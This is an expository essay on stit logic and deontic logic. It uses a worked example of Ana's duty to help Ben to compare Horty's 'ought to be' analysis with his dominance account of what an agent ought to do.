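# Stit logic and the duty to help: "ought to do" against "ought to be"

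## Branching time, choices and what it means to see to something

Stit logic is a formal logic of agency, and its name abbreviates "sees to it that". It is a branch of modal logic, the study of expressions such as "necessarily" and "possibly". In stit logic, whether Ana sees to it that the door is shut depends on the futures that her choice leaves open. Philosophers developed the modern form of the logic from the 1980s onwards. One of them, John Horty, added values to it to build a theory of obligation in which what an agent ought to do can differ from what ought to be the case.

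Duties to help are a good test of that difference. Suppose that Ana owes Ben help. She could bring him food or give him money, and either would count. A logic could express this duty by putting "it ought to be that" in front of the sentence "Ana helps Ben", or by tying the "ought" to the choices that Ana actually has. People use "it ought to be that" to evaluate states of affairs, including ones that nobody can act on any more. McNamara, in *Deontic Logic*, a survey of the field, gives the example that early humans ought not to have exterminated the Neanderthals. An "ought" tied to Ana's choices is more practical, because it is supposed to help her decide what to do.

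Stit logic has to represent duties that don't require any particular act. Such duties also arise outside charity. McNamara describes someone who must contact another person on business and can email, telephone or visit. He has to do one of these, but he doesn't have to do any particular one.

### Imperfect duties

Moral philosophers, following Kant, call beneficence an imperfect duty, meaning a duty that leaves the agent some choice, or latitude, about how, when, whom or how much to help. *Distributive Justice and Beneficence* defines it as a duty to contribute substantially, relative to one's ability, to assisting people in need over the long run, which leaves all four fairly open. Latitude about the means is the mildest sort. Even a debtor can usually choose between cash and a bank transfer, and nobody considers the debt an imperfect duty for that reason. Kant stressed the latitude to do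 more or less.

According to the Kant Lexicon's entry *Perfect duties*, Kant held that perfect duties are owed, while imperfect duties are meritorious and not owed. So "Ana owes Ben help" either uses "owes" more loosely than Kant did or describes a duty owed to a particular person, with the means left open. The example works on both readings.

### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission, and its benchmark system is standard deontic logic. It adds an operator O, "it ought to be that", to ordinary propositional logic, along with two axioms and a rule:

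- O(A → B) → (OA → OB)
- OA → ¬O¬A
- If A is a theorem, so is OA.

OA is true at a world when A holds in all the worlds that are ideal relative to that world, and there is always at least one. (McNamara prefers "acceptable" because he thinks "ideal" is a loaded word.) No axiom leads from OA to A, since people do break their obligations. In this system, whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory. If A → B is a theorem, the rule gives O(A → B), and the first axiom then lets us derive OB from OA.

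This language has no way to mark who does what. It represents "Ana helps Ben" by a single sentence letter, just as it does "it rains". The gap is partly a historical accident. When Georg Henrik von Wright started modern deontic logic in 1951, he applied his operator to names of kinds of act, as in "attending is obligatory". Other logicians soon switched to whole sentences, which combine more easily, and von Wright followed them.

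Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, argues that the gap causes serious problems. He holds that the object of an obligation must always be an agentive sentence, one saying that somebody sees to something, and that any theory of obligation that allows other objects will be wrong. He even suspects that there is no such thing as an "ought to be". Most writers on this topic have kept both kinds of "ought" and asked how they are related, which seems the better policy, if only because comparing the two requires keeping both.

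### A short history of "sees to it that"

Belnap traces the idea of seeing to something to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something be so or not be so. In 1957 Stig Kanger put "ought" in front of "Y sees to it that", without comment. Brian Chellas gave the first explicit semantics in 1969, in which an agent sees to it that A if A is true at all the worlds under the agent's control. It was unclear what "under the agent's control" meant, and Belnap complains that a series of successors never made it much clearer.

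The account of seeing to something that caught on builds on Arthur Prior and Richmond Thomason's logic of time, in which the future branches like a tree. Lennart Åqvist saw that such a tree could also represent agency, much as a game tree represents moves, and Franz von Kutschera had published nearly all the essential ideas by 1986. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff published their own theory in 1988 and coined the abbreviation "stit".

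### Moments and histories

A moment is an instantaneous state of the whole world, not a second on the clock. Moments are ordered from earlier to later, and this order may branch towards the future but never towards the past. This means that if two different moments both come before a third, one of the two comes before the other. A history is a complete path through the resulting tree, representing one full course of events. Many histories can pass through the same moment m, and they all share their past up to m.

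On some histories through Monday morning, Ben gets by this week, and on others he does not. In stit logic, a sentence is therefore true or false at a moment paired with a history through it, usually written m/h. "Ben will get by" can be true at m/h1 and false at m/h5, although m is the same moment in both.

A sentence A is settled at a moment m, written □A, if A is true on every history through m. By Monday, what Ben ate on Sunday is settled, and so is anything about the future that can no longer turn out otherwise. A is possible at m, written ◇A, if A is true on at least one history through m.

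### Choices

At each moment, each agent's choices partition the histories through that moment, so every history belongs to exactly one choice. By acting, the agent selects one choice and rules out the histories in the others. The selected choice usually still contains several histories, because what happens also depends on chance and on what other people do.

The theory includes very little of what goes on inside the agent. A choice is only a constraint on what can happen next, with no duration and no intention behind it. An agent may have just one choice at a moment, containing every history through that moment. Belnap remarks that this is perhaps true of most of us most of the time, and certainly when we are asleep. A choice also cannot separate two histories that have not yet divided. If two histories do not divide until Thursday, nothing Ana does on Monday can select one and exclude the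 other.

Another limit of ordinary stit logic is that its language has no names for choices, which appear only in the models. A formula can therefore describe what Ana brings about but cannot mention the action by which she does so. Xu points this out in *Combinations of Stit and Actions* and builds a richer system with sentences of the form "by doing e, the agent sees to it that A".

With more than one agent, the theory adds a condition called the independence of agents. Any combination of choices at a moment, one for each agent, must have at least one history in common, so no agent's choice can make another's simultaneous choice impossible. Xu illustrates this with rock, paper, scissors, where each player can throw any of the three signs whatever the other throws.

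### Two ways of seeing to it

The simpler stit operator is cstit, whose "c" honours Chellas. At m/h, Ana c-sees to it that A if A holds on every history in the choice that she makes in h. In symbols:

m/h ⊨ [Ana cstit: A] if and only if m/h′ ⊨ A for every h′ in the choice of Ana's that contains h.

An agent sees to something only if her choice guarantees it. McNamara's review *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty* attacks this strict demand with the case of a gunman and a gust of wind that could have blown but didn't. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) illustrate the demand with a small model in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*. One of the agent's choices contains four histories, and A is true on three of them. Even if the agent makes that choice and A comes true, the agent has not seen to it, because the choice left open the fourth history, on which A is false.

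Cstit has the odd consequence that Ana c-sees to whatever is already settled, because what is settled holds on every history through the moment and therefore on every history in her choice. *Seeing to it that*, a set of lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives the example that if rain is already settled, the agent c-sees to it that it rains. Belnap gives an example closer to our subject. A rescuer who sees to the bandaging of an injured man has not thereby seen to it that anyone was injured. Cstit implies that the rescuer has, since any choice that guarantees a bandaged injured man also guarantees an injured man.

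The deliberative operator dstit removes the oddity with a second condition. Ana d-sees to it that A if she c-sees to it that A and A is not already settled. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, developed this operator at length, and von Kutschera had reached it independently. There was an injured man whatever the rescuer chose, so the rescuer does not d-see to it that there is one. The two operators and settledness are closely related, as Xu shows, and any one of them can be defined from the other two:

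- [Ana dstit: A] is [Ana cstit: A] ∧ ¬□A
- [Ana cstit: A] is [Ana dstit: A] ∨ □A
- □A is [Ana cstit: A] ∧ ¬[Ana dstit: A]

Logicians tend to work with cstit, which has the tidier logic, and add the second condition when they need it.

That condition has a philosophical price, and McNamara objects to it. It makes agency depend on a real alternative. If determinism were true, only one history would pass through each moment, every truth would be settled, and nobody would ever d-see to anything. Many philosophers think that people could act perfectly well in a deterministic world, and they will not want a logic to tell them otherwise. I doubt that

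 this matters much for duties to help, which arise where people take themselves to have options.

We can define ability with the operators we already have. Ana can see to it that A if it is possible that she sees to it, written ◇[Ana cstit: A], or with dstit in place of cstit if we want to leave out what is settled anyway. This means that at least one of her choices guarantees A, though she need not know which. In this sense, someone facing a row of face-down cards can pick the queen of diamonds, because one of the available choices is to pick that card. *Doing Without Action Types* calls this the causal sense of ability and contrasts it with an epistemic sense, which requires knowledge.

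With these pieces we can separate four sentences that everyday speech runs together. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do it for a car that changes lanes, and it works equally well for Ben:

- Ben will get by.
- Ana sees to it that Ben gets by.
- Ana can see to it that Ben gets by.
- Ana ought to see to it that Ben gets by.

The tree and the choices give the truth conditions of the first three. The fourth also needs a way to tell better histories from worse ones.

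### Ana, Ben and Carl

Ben has an empty larder and an unpaid bill. Ana can choose to bring him food (K1), give him money (K2) or do nothing (K3). At the same moment, and independently of her, Carl either pays Ben's bill (S1) or buys him groceries (S2). A state, for Ana, is one combination of choices by everyone else. Carl is the only other agent, so his two choices are the two states she may face. Each pair of choices yields exactly one history, so there are six histories.

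| | S1: Carl pays the bill | S2: Carl buys groceries |
|---|---|---|
| **K1: Ana brings food** | h1: value 10, Ben gets by | h2: value 4, Ben gets by |
| **K2: Ana gives money** | h3: value 4, Ben gets by | h4: value 10, Ben gets by |
| **K3: Ana does nothing** | h5: value 0, Ben does not get by | h6: value 0, Ben does not get by |

The numbers are illustrative. They represent a story in which Ben needs help from both people to get by and does best when their contributions complement each other. Each value belongs to a whole history and does not affect what anyone sees to. Horty later uses the values to rank Ana's choices by dominance.

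On h1, Ana brings food and Carl pays the bill. Her choice K1 contains h1 and h2, and Ben gets by on both, so she c-sees to it that Ben gets by. He fails to get by on h5 and h6, so it was not settled that he would, and she also d-sees to it. The same is true of K2, so Ana has two ways of guaranteeing that Ben gets by.

Ana can also guarantee that Ben does not get by. He does not get by on either history in K3, so if she does nothing, she sees to it, in both senses, that he does not get by. The theory has no separate category for standing by, and K3 constrains the future as firmly as the other two choices do, though this may sound harsh on someone who merely stayed at home.

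Ana cannot guarantee the best result for Ben. The value is 10 only on h1 and h4, but K1 contains h2 as well as h1, and K2 contains h3 as well as h4. If she brings food and Carl happens to pay the bill, Ben gets the best result, but Ana has not seen to it. Carl has not seen to it either, because his choice S1 also contains h3 and h5. Ana and Carl together have seen to it, because h1 is the only history in both K1 and S1.

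The table below collects the results, using dstit, so that "can" leaves out whatever is settled anyway.

| Sentence | True on | Can Ana see to it? | Can Carl see to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana brings food | h1, h2 | Yes | No |
| Ana brings food or gives money | h1, h2, h3, h4 | Yes | No |
| Ben gets by | h1, h2, h3, h4 | Yes | No |
| Ben does not get by | h5, h6 | Yes | No |
| Ben gets the best result | h1, h4 | No | No |
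| Carl pays the bill | h1, h3, h5 | No | Yes |
| Carl pays the bill or buys groceries | all six | No | No |

Ana's inability to make Carl pay the bill is an instance of a general result. Independence implies that one agent can c-see to it that another agent c-sees to it that A only where A is already settled. Suppose that Ana's choice K guarantees that Carl c-sees to it that A. Let h be any history through the moment, and let S be Carl's choice on h. By independence, K and S share some history. On that shared history Carl c-sees to it that A, so A holds throughout S, and therefore on h. Since h was arbitrary, A is settled. Ana may telephone Carl beforehand and persuade him to pay, but that is a choice at an earlier moment.

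The second row of the table, "Ana brings food or gives money", is the example's closest equivalent to the plain sentence "Ana helps Ben". Ana can see to it that this "or" sentence is true, but none of her choices is just to help in general. She helps by bringing food or by giving money, and either one makes the "or" sentence true.

However, an agent can see to an "or" sentence without seeing to either of its parts. If Ana brings food, she guarantees that Ben gets either the best result or the middling one, worth 4. She doesn't guarantee either result in particular, because which one he gets depends on Carl.

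## Reading "Ana ought to help" as "it ought to be that Ana helps"

In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) examines the common assumption that what an agent ought to do is simply what it ought to be that the agent does, and concludes that it is mistaken. The assumption still handles the ordinary case of helping quite well, and only an unusual case reveals the mistake.

### What ought to be

Horty gives every history a number, which ranks it against all the others and stays the same from one moment to the next. It ought to be that A, written OA, when A holds on all the best histories through the moment:

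m/h ⊨ OA if and only if m/h′ ⊨ A for every best history h′ through m.

The best histories still open at m take the place of the ideal worlds of standard deontic logic. Sometimes there are no best histories, because for each one there is a better one. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, give a definition that covers this case too. OA is true at m when there is a history through m such that A holds on it and on every history through m that is at least as good as it. With finitely many histories, this is equivalent to A holding on all the best ones.

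All the principles of standard deontic logic hold for this operator. *Session 10* (2019), from the Bochum lecture notes, lists some further ones, including:

- □A → OA
- OA → ◇A

Whatever is settled ought to be, and whatever ought to be is still possible. Both principles hold because the best histories through m are among the histories through m.

McNamara, in his review of Horty's book, finds this hard to accept as an account of what ought to be. It is now settled that some children will die of starvation, and surely that ought not to be the case. But some children starve on every history through the present moment, including the best ones, so Horty's definition implies that it ought to be that some children starve. The same goes for the extermination of the Neanderthals. McNamara adds that even a utilitarian can say both that we ought to cause Jones some pain to spare him worse and that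 it ought to be that nobody suffers.

O is therefore best understood as a forward-looking "ought", about the best outcome still possible from the present moment. Considering only what is still possible is useful when somebody has already failed in a duty. *Session 10* takes an example from Horty in which Anne ought to fly to her aunt and, if she doesn't, ought to call. At the first moment, the best history is worth 8. If Anne stays at home, that history is no longer open, and she calls on the best of those that remain. It now ought to be that she calls, although the values of the histories haven't changed.

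### The Meinong-Chisholm analysis

The proposal that "Ana ought to help" means "it ought to be that Ana helps" takes its name from the philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm. In stit logic, it becomes precise. Ana ought to see to it that A just in case it ought to be that she sees to it:

O[Ana cstit: A]

"It ought to be that Ana helps" is true when, on each of the best histories, Ana makes a choice that guarantees A. She doesn't have to make the same choice on all of them.

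In our example, the best histories, both worth 10, are h1, where Ana brings food and Carl pays the bill, and h4, where Ana gives money and Carl buys groceries. Ana chooses K1 on h1 and K2 on h4, and either choice guarantees that Ben gets by. So Ana ought to see to it that Ben gets by. Neither bringing food nor giving money is obligatory, because she does each on only one of the two best histories.

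| Sentence | Ought it to be? | Ought Ana to see to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben gets by | Yes | Yes |
| Ana brings food | No | No |
| Ana gives money | No | No |
| Ana brings food or gives money | Yes | Yes |
| Ben gets the best result | Yes | No |
| Carl pays the bill | No | No |
| Carl pays the bill or buys groceries | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row matters most for duties to help. O(A or B) can be true while OA and OB are both false, so the old operator can represent a duty that leaves open how to help, without a special logic of agency.

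The analysis also separates what ought to be from what Ana ought to do. It ought to be that Ben gets the best result, since he gets it on h1 and h4. But none of Ana's choices guarantees it, so it is false that she ought to see to it. In general, O[Ana cstit: A] implies that Ana can see to it that A. This is a version of the principle, often credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can". O[Ana cstit: A] also implies OA, so whatever Ana ought to see to ought to be the case.

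The last row is odd, because Ana doesn't bring about what Carl does. It is true only because cstit counts an agent as seeing to whatever is settled. Horty keeps cstit. Dstit would remove the oddity, but it would also break the rule that every theorem is obligatory, since nobody can d-see to a theorem.

### Geach's and Harman's objections

Peter Geach thought that the analysis fails to distinguish whose duty it is. Lokhorst (1999), in *Geach's Deontic Quantifier*, summarises Geach's argument, which goes back to Anselm. "John beats up Tom" and "Tom is beaten up by John" describe the same possible state of affairs. If "ought" evaluates states of affairs, then "John ought to beat up Tom" and "Tom ought to be beaten up by John" must be equivalent. But the first could be an instruction to John, while the second is hard to read as an instruction to Tom.

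McNamara gives the version that Horty discusses. Necessarily, Fred dances with Ginger if and only if Ginger dances with Fred. So it ought to be that Fred dances with Ginger if and only if it ought to be that Ginger dances with Fred. According to the Meinong-Chisholm analysis, then, Fred ought to dance with Ginger if and only if Ginger ought to dance with Fred. Skibra (2022), in *Ought and agency*, uses a story to show why this looks wrong. Tom promised Bill a dance and has neglected him all evening. Tom ought to dance with Bill, but Bill has done nothing wrong and owes Tom no dance.

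Gilbert Harman made a similar complaint. In a passage that Skibra quotes, he says that "ought" sometimes describes a possible state of affairs and sometimes relates an agent to a possible course of action. A single operator on states of affairs seems unable to distinguish the two. *Session 10* gives the example "Albert ought to win the medal". Someone who says this may mean that Albert has trained hard and deserves it, or that he had better win it for his team.

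Horty replies that both objections overlook the agency operator. Let p be the sentence "Fred and Ginger dance together". Adding the operator gives two more sentences, "Fred sees to it that p" and "Ginger sees to it that p". The order of the names in p doesn't matter, but O[Fred cstit: p] and O[Ginger cstit: p] are about different people's choices, and one can be true without the other.

The same distinction resolves Albert's case. In the Bochum model, if he does his best, he either wins, which is worth 8, or performs well without winning, which is worth 5. If he makes only a moderate effort, the result is worth 2. It ought to be that he wins, but it is false that he ought to see to it that he wins, because he can't guarantee winning. He ought to see to it that he does his best.

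McNamara questions Horty's dancing model. It takes two to dance, so one would expect Ginger to be able to refuse, but in the model neither dancer can see to it that he or she doesn't dance. Ginger will be unable to refuse in any model where O[Fred cstit: p] is true, because Fred must then have a choice that guarantees that they dance. If Ginger had a choice that guaranteed that they didn't, independence would require the two choices to share a history, and on that history they would both dance and not dance. So if Ginger is free to refuse, Fred has no duty to see to it that they dance, and at most has a duty to ask. McNamara wonders why asking shouldn't count as bringing the dance about, if she accepts.

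Helping is often more one-sided than dancing, and in one-sided cases Horty's reply works without any such trouble. Suppose Ben is too ill to do anything about the food Ana brings, so he has only one choice, which contains every history. Ana ought to see to it that she helps Ben. Ben has no duty to see to it that she helps him, because he sees to only what is settled. Her help isn't settled, since she can still choose not to give it. But if Ben can turn the food away at the door, he is in Ginger's position, and Ana can guarantee only that she offers it.

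Geach's own remedy was to treat "ought to pay" as a predicate that attaches to a person's name, as "is tall" does. Lokhorst answers that we can define such predicates inside standard modal logic. John "ought to beat up Tom" if he satisfies the condition "it ought to be that x beats up Tom". According to Lokhorst, this also makes Anselm's two sentences non-equivalent. However, they differ only if the names "John" and "Tom" can refer to different people in different possible worlds. If each name always refers to the same man, both sentences mean that it ought to be that John beats up Tom, and we again cannot mark who has the duty. Horty's reply to Geach is better, because Horty's operator marks the agent directly.

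### The gambling problem

Horty defends the analysis against Geach and Harman but rejects it on other grounds. Suppose an agent has 5 dollars and can either gamble it or keep it. Gambling leaves her with 10 dollars if she wins and nothing if she loses. Nothing else is at stake, and she doesn't know the odds.

The Meinong-Chisholm analysis implies that she ought to gamble, because the best history is the one where she gambles and wins. On that history, her choice guarantees that she gambles, so it ought to be that she sees to it that she gambles. This is a strange conclusion, since she may well come out worse by gambling. In the version in *Session 10*, an agent who gambles may end up with −20, when refraining would have given her a safe 5, yet the analysis still implies that she ought to gamble.

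The same problem can arise with a duty to help. Ben lies trapped under a collapsed house. Ana can try to dig him out at no risk to herself, which will either free him unhurt (worth 10) or bring down the rest of the roof and kill him (worth 0). Or she can pass him food and water through a gap until a rescue crew arrives, in which case he is sure to survive but will lose a leg (worth 5).

There is one best history, on which Ana digs and the roof holds. She chooses to dig on that history, so O[Ana cstit: Ana digs] is true. On this analysis, she ought to take the chance and dig, but she isn't obliged to free Ben unhurt, because she can't guarantee that.

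The odds make no difference, but the table below adds them for comparison. It also gives the expected value of digging, which is the value of success multiplied by its probability, since failure is worth 0.

| Chance that the roof holds | Expected value of digging | Value of passing food and water | What the analysis requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 5 | Digging |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | Digging |
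| 10% | 1 | 5 | Digging |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 5 | Digging |

If the chance of success is 90%, many people would agree that Ana ought to dig, but that chance plays no part in the analysis. The answer is the same at 0.1%, when digging would almost certainly kill Ben even though she could have saved his life. Making failure worse, say −1,000, or raising the value of the safe option to 9 wouldn't change the answer either. As long as the single best history is one on which Ana digs, the analysis implies that she ought to dig. Decision theorists call this rule maximax. It selects the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is.

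The problem also arises outside dramatic rescues. If we lower the value of h4 in the table for Ana and Carl, where Ana gives money and Carl buys groceries, from 10 to 9.9, then h1 is the only best history and Ana ought to bring food. Yet if Carl buys groceries, money is worth 9.9 and food only 4. Before the change, Ana was free to choose between food and money only because h1 and h4 were exactly tied for best. The old operator can represent latitude in how to help, but a difference of 0.1 removes it.

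According to Pigozzi and van der Torre, this reading goes wrong because an "ought to be" concerns the best histories, while an "ought to do" should concern the best actions. An action is a set of histories, some of which may be much worse than others, so we can't judge it by its best member alone. To judge actions, we have to extend the ranking of histories to sets of histories.

Horty ranks actions by dominance rather than expected value, because he thinks probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless, especially when the outcome depends on what other agents choose. Neither gambling nor keeping the money dominates the other, so the agent has no duty to do either.

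### Whose money is it?

In *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book, Bartha (2002) agrees that the example is convincing but finds a flaw in how Horty sets it up. In Horty's theory, the value of a history is supposed to count everyone's good, but the history on which the gambler wins is best only from the gambler's point of view, because the bookie has to pay her.

If we also count changes in the bookie's wealth, a win gives the gambler 10 dollars and costs the bookie 5, for a total of 5. A loss leaves the gambler with nothing and the bookie 5 dollars richer, so the total is still 5. If she doesn't bet, she keeps her 5 and the bookie's wealth doesn't change. All the histories are equally good, so all of them are best. The gambler bets on some of them and refrains on others, so under the analysis she has no obligation to do either, and the example is no longer a counterexample.

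Bartha suggests replacing the bet with a decision about whether to allow research that could bring cheap energy to everybody or end in nuclear disaster. The example of the trapped man works just as well. If the roof holds, Ben is better off and nobody else is worse off, and if it falls, nobody gains from his death. The values 10, 5 and 0 can therefore be overall values, and the analysis still implies that Ana ought to dig. Bartha's broader complaint, that the theory should let values differ between agents, is a separate issue.

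### Does it ought to be that Ana digs?

McNamara's objection to the gambling argument is harder to answer. The argument relies on the principle that whatever is necessary for something that ought to be also ought to be. In symbols, OA and □(A → B) imply OB. The agent can't win without gambling, so if it ought to be that she wins, it ought to be that she gambles. The principle holds for Horty's operator because if A holds on all the best histories and B holds wherever A does, then B holds on them too. McNamara points out that many philosophers reject the principle and that Horty doesn't discuss it.

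They have reasons to reject the principle. The standard example is about helping. Suppose it ought to be that Ana helps a man whom thieves have robbed. She can't do so unless thieves have robbed him, so by the principle it ought to be that thieves robbed him, which is absurd. In another example, Ross's paradox, "you ought to mail the letter" implies "you ought to mail it or burn it", since one can't mail it without doing one or the other. Pigozzi and van der Torre report that people usually attribute this paradox to the way we use "or" in ordinary language.

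If the principle fails, it may be true that Ben ought to come out unhurt and false that Ana ought to dig, even though he can't come out unhurt unless she digs. Someone could then keep the Meinong-Chisholm analysis and attribute the problem to O. This seems right as far as it goes, because the gambling problem refutes the analysis only when combined with the view that what ought to be is whatever holds on the best histories.

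When the roof has one chance in a thousand of holding, "it ought to be that Ana digs" is true if it means only that things would go best if she dug and got lucky. But then the analysis gives her terrible advice. If we read the sentence as a recommendation, it is false, and Horty's O is wrong about what ought to be.

A defender of the analysis who takes this second line must supply a different "ought to be" and assess "Ana digs" by the bad histories that digging leaves open as well as by the good one. But that amounts to ranking Ana's actions by their possible results, as Horty does, and calling the conclusion an "ought to be". The defender would keep the form of the analysis but give up the idea that made it attractive, that we could work out Ana's duties from a ranking of whole courses of events.

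### Does English have a separate "ought" for agents?

Philosophers of language have a related dispute about the English word "ought". Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, argues that it has two senses. The evaluative sense applies to states of affairs, as in "there ought to be world peace", and the deliberative sense relates an agent to an action.

His main character is Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health insurance, and now needs expensive treatment for kidney disease. If anyone deserves to win the lottery, Larry does, so in one sense he ought to win it. But if Larry asks for advice about what he ought to do, telling him to win the lottery would be no use. The "ought" in his question settles what to do. It implies that he can do it and that people may hold him to account if he doesn't. It is also closer to obligation than the "ought" of desert is.

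Schroeder considers the rival explanation that Horty and Belnap suggested, in which "ought" has one meaning and "Larry wins the lottery" is ambiguous. That sentence could report something Larry does or something that happens to him. Stit logic draws this distinction by including or omitting the agency operator. Schroeder grants that the explanation works fairly well for Larry and even predicts that only the agentive reading requires ability, but he has two arguments against it.

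If the ambiguity were in "Larry wins the lottery", it should also appear in "it ought to be that Larry wins the lottery". Schroeder finds no reading of that longer sentence that gives Larry advice. "Larry seemed to win the lottery" doesn't have a similar pair of readings either.

In his other argument, Schroeder revives Anselm's point about the passive. "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" can be advice to Bill, but "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" can't. Bill does the kissing in both, so the difference can't come from whether the embedded sentence describes him as acting. Schroeder compares "wants" with "seems". "Bill wants to kiss Lucy" differs in meaning from "Lucy wants to be kissed by Bill", whereas "Bill seems to kiss Lucy" means the same as "Lucy seems to be kissed by Bill". He concludes that "ought" sometimes has a real place for an agent as its subject, like "wants", and sometimes has none,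 like "seems".

Klimczyk (2017), in *'Ought', Agents and Ambiguity That Matters*, defends the rival explanation. She describes Fearful Leo, who can't bear to make decisions. His therapist tells him to stop asking whether he ought to exercise and to ask instead whether it ought to be that he exercises. Leo does so and manages to decide. Klimczyk infers that the impersonal sentence can settle what to do. This is not very convincing, because Leo may be using the impersonal sentence as a private stand-in for the question that frightens him. His use of it would then tell us little about what the sentence normally means.

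Klimczyk's positive proposal is more interesting for duties to help. She thinks the important ambiguity is whether the agent must do the thing herself or may leave the essential part to someone else. "Ana ought to feed Ben" seems to leave this open. But Klimczyk admits that once we allow such readings, they have no obvious end, since Ana might get Carl to get a neighbour to feed Ben.

Skibra takes a position between the two. He accepts that the objections to the older explanation are decisive but keeps a single meaning for "ought". On his view, the agentive reading arises when speakers reinterpret the embedded clause to include an extra agent, a kind of repair linguists call coercion. The resulting form, "ought" applied to an agency operator applied to a sentence, is close to O[Ana cstit: A], but Skibra wants more from the operator than stit logic supplies. Suppose Tom decides to kiss Bill,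 becomes so nervous that he stumbles, and lands mouth-first on Bill. According to Skibra, an account of the agentive "ought" should be able to distinguish this from a proper kiss. Stit logic can't do this because it doesn't represent intentions.

Schroeder's evidence about the English passive is good, and it counts against reading Horty's formulas as a grammar of English sentences, though Schroeder notes that logicians of agency haven't tried to provide one. But the grammar doesn't affect the gambling problem. If Skibra is right and "Ana ought to dig" has the form O[Ana cstit: Ana digs], the sentence will still be true whatever the odds, as long as O depends only on the best histories. If Schroeder is right and "ought" relates Ana directly to an action, we still need a way to tell which of her actions is best.

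## The dominance account of what an agent ought to do

Horty's alternative to the Meinong-Chisholm analysis ranks Ana's actions instead of whole courses of events. Since actions are sets of histories, Horty first compares such sets, then uses that comparison to rank actions, and derives Ana's duties from the actions that no other action dominates. He writes this "ought" as ⊙.

### Comparing sets of histories

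Let X and Y be two sets of histories through the same moment. Y is at least as good as X when every history in Y has at least as high a value as every history in X:

X ≤ Y if and only if Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in X and every h′ in Y.

Y is better than X when X ≤ Y holds and Y ≤ X does not.

This is a demanding test. For finite sets, Y is at least as good as X exactly when the lowest value in Y is at least as high as the highest value in X. A set with the values 5 and 7 is therefore better than a set with the values 2 and 5. But a set with a thousand histories worth 10 and one worth 4 is incomparable with a set whose only history is worth 5, because neither is at least as good as the other. The test does not average values or count histories, because either would require some view about how likely the histories are.

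### Comparing actions state by state

We could simply apply this test to actions, as Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) do in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*. Horty doesn't, because the direct test misses some clear cases. Suppose that Ana can bring Ben food or stay at home, while Carl is either generous or stingy towards Ben. The numbers are again illustrative.

| | Carl is generous | Carl is stingy |
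|---|---|---|
| **Ana brings food** | 10 | 4 |
| **Ana stays at home** | 6 | 0 |

The direct test can't rank these actions, since bringing food might lead to 4 and staying at home might lead to 6. Yet bringing food is obviously better. If Carl is generous, bringing food leads to 10 and staying at home leads to 6. If he is stingy, they lead to 4 and 0. Comparing 4 with 6 is misleading because it credits staying at home with a benefit that comes from Carl's generosity.

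This is sure-thing reasoning, which goes back to the decision theorist Leonard Savage. If one action is better than another in every possible circumstance, it is better even if nobody knows which circumstance holds. The reasoning works only if the choice of action doesn't affect the circumstances. Suppose instead that Carl waits to see what Ana does and is generous only if she stays at home. Then bringing food leads to 4 and staying at home leads to 6, so Ana should stay at home.

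Horty therefore limits Ana's circumstances to what the other agents choose at the same moment as she does, since simultaneous choices can't be responses to one another. Each combination of these choices is one of her states. If Carl responds later, his response is part of the histories that Ana's action leaves open.

For an action K and a state S, let K ∩ S be the set of histories that belong to both. These are the histories that remain open if Ana does K while the others do S. We can now compare two actions state by state:

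K ≼ K′ if and only if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every state S.

K′ dominates K when K ≼ K′ holds and K′ ≼ K does not, which means that K′ is at least as good as K in every state and better in at least one.

Game theorists call this weak dominance, as Bentzen (2009) points out in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*. Their strict dominance requires every outcome of one action to be better than every outcome of the other in each state. The difference matters when help may turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose that Ben will be fine if Carl comes, whatever Ana does, but will need Ana if Carl stays away. Helping is worth 10 in both states, while staying at home is worth 10 if Carl comes and 0 if he doesn't. Helping dominates staying at home in Horty's sense, though not strictly, and this is enough to rule out staying at home.

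### The truth condition

An action is optimal if no other available action dominates it. With finitely many choices, at least one action is always optimal. Bentzen repeats Horty's proof of this. If an action isn't optimal, another action dominates it. If that one isn't optimal either, a third dominates it, and so on. This sequence can never return to an earlier action, so it has to end, and it can end only at an optimal action.

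Ana ought to see to it that A when every optimal action guarantees A:

m/h ⊨ ⊙[Ana cstit: A] if and only if A holds on every history in every action that is optimal for Ana at m.

The right-hand side doesn't mention h, so Ana's duties at m are the same on every history through m, whether or not she fulfils them. For Bentzen, this justifies talking about what an agent ought to do in a situation, not just what the agent ought to do given how things turn out.

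In our main example, where Ana can bring food (K1), give money (K2) or do nothing (K3), we only have to compare single numbers.

| Comparison | S1: Carl pays the bill | S2: Carl buys groceries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **K1 and K2** | 10 against 4 | 4 against 10 | Incomparable |
| **K1 and K3** | 10 against 0 | 4 against 0 | K1 dominates K3 |
| **K2 and K3** | 4 against 0 | 10 against 0 | K2 dominates K3 |

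K1 and K2 are optimal. Ben gets by on all four of their histories, so Ana ought to see to it that he gets by. She also ought to see to it that she brings food or gives money. She has no duty to bring food, since K2 is optimal and doesn't guarantee it. Likewise, she has no duty to give money. She also has no duty to see to it that Ben gets the best result, because neither action guarantees that.

The Meinong-Chisholm analysis gave the same answers, but lowering the value of h4 from 10 to 9.9 was enough for it to imply that Ana ought to bring food. The dominance account still leaves her free to choose after that change, because money remains better than food if Carl buys groceries. She loses that freedom only if h4 falls to 4, the value of food in the same state. Food then dominates money because it is at least as good in both states and better in one.

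However, the size of the stakes in each state makes no difference on this account. Suppose h4 is worth 4.1. Choosing money could then leave Ben 0.1 better off or 6 worse off, and Ana would still be free to choose it. That freedom looks more like a gap in the ranking than legitimate latitude.

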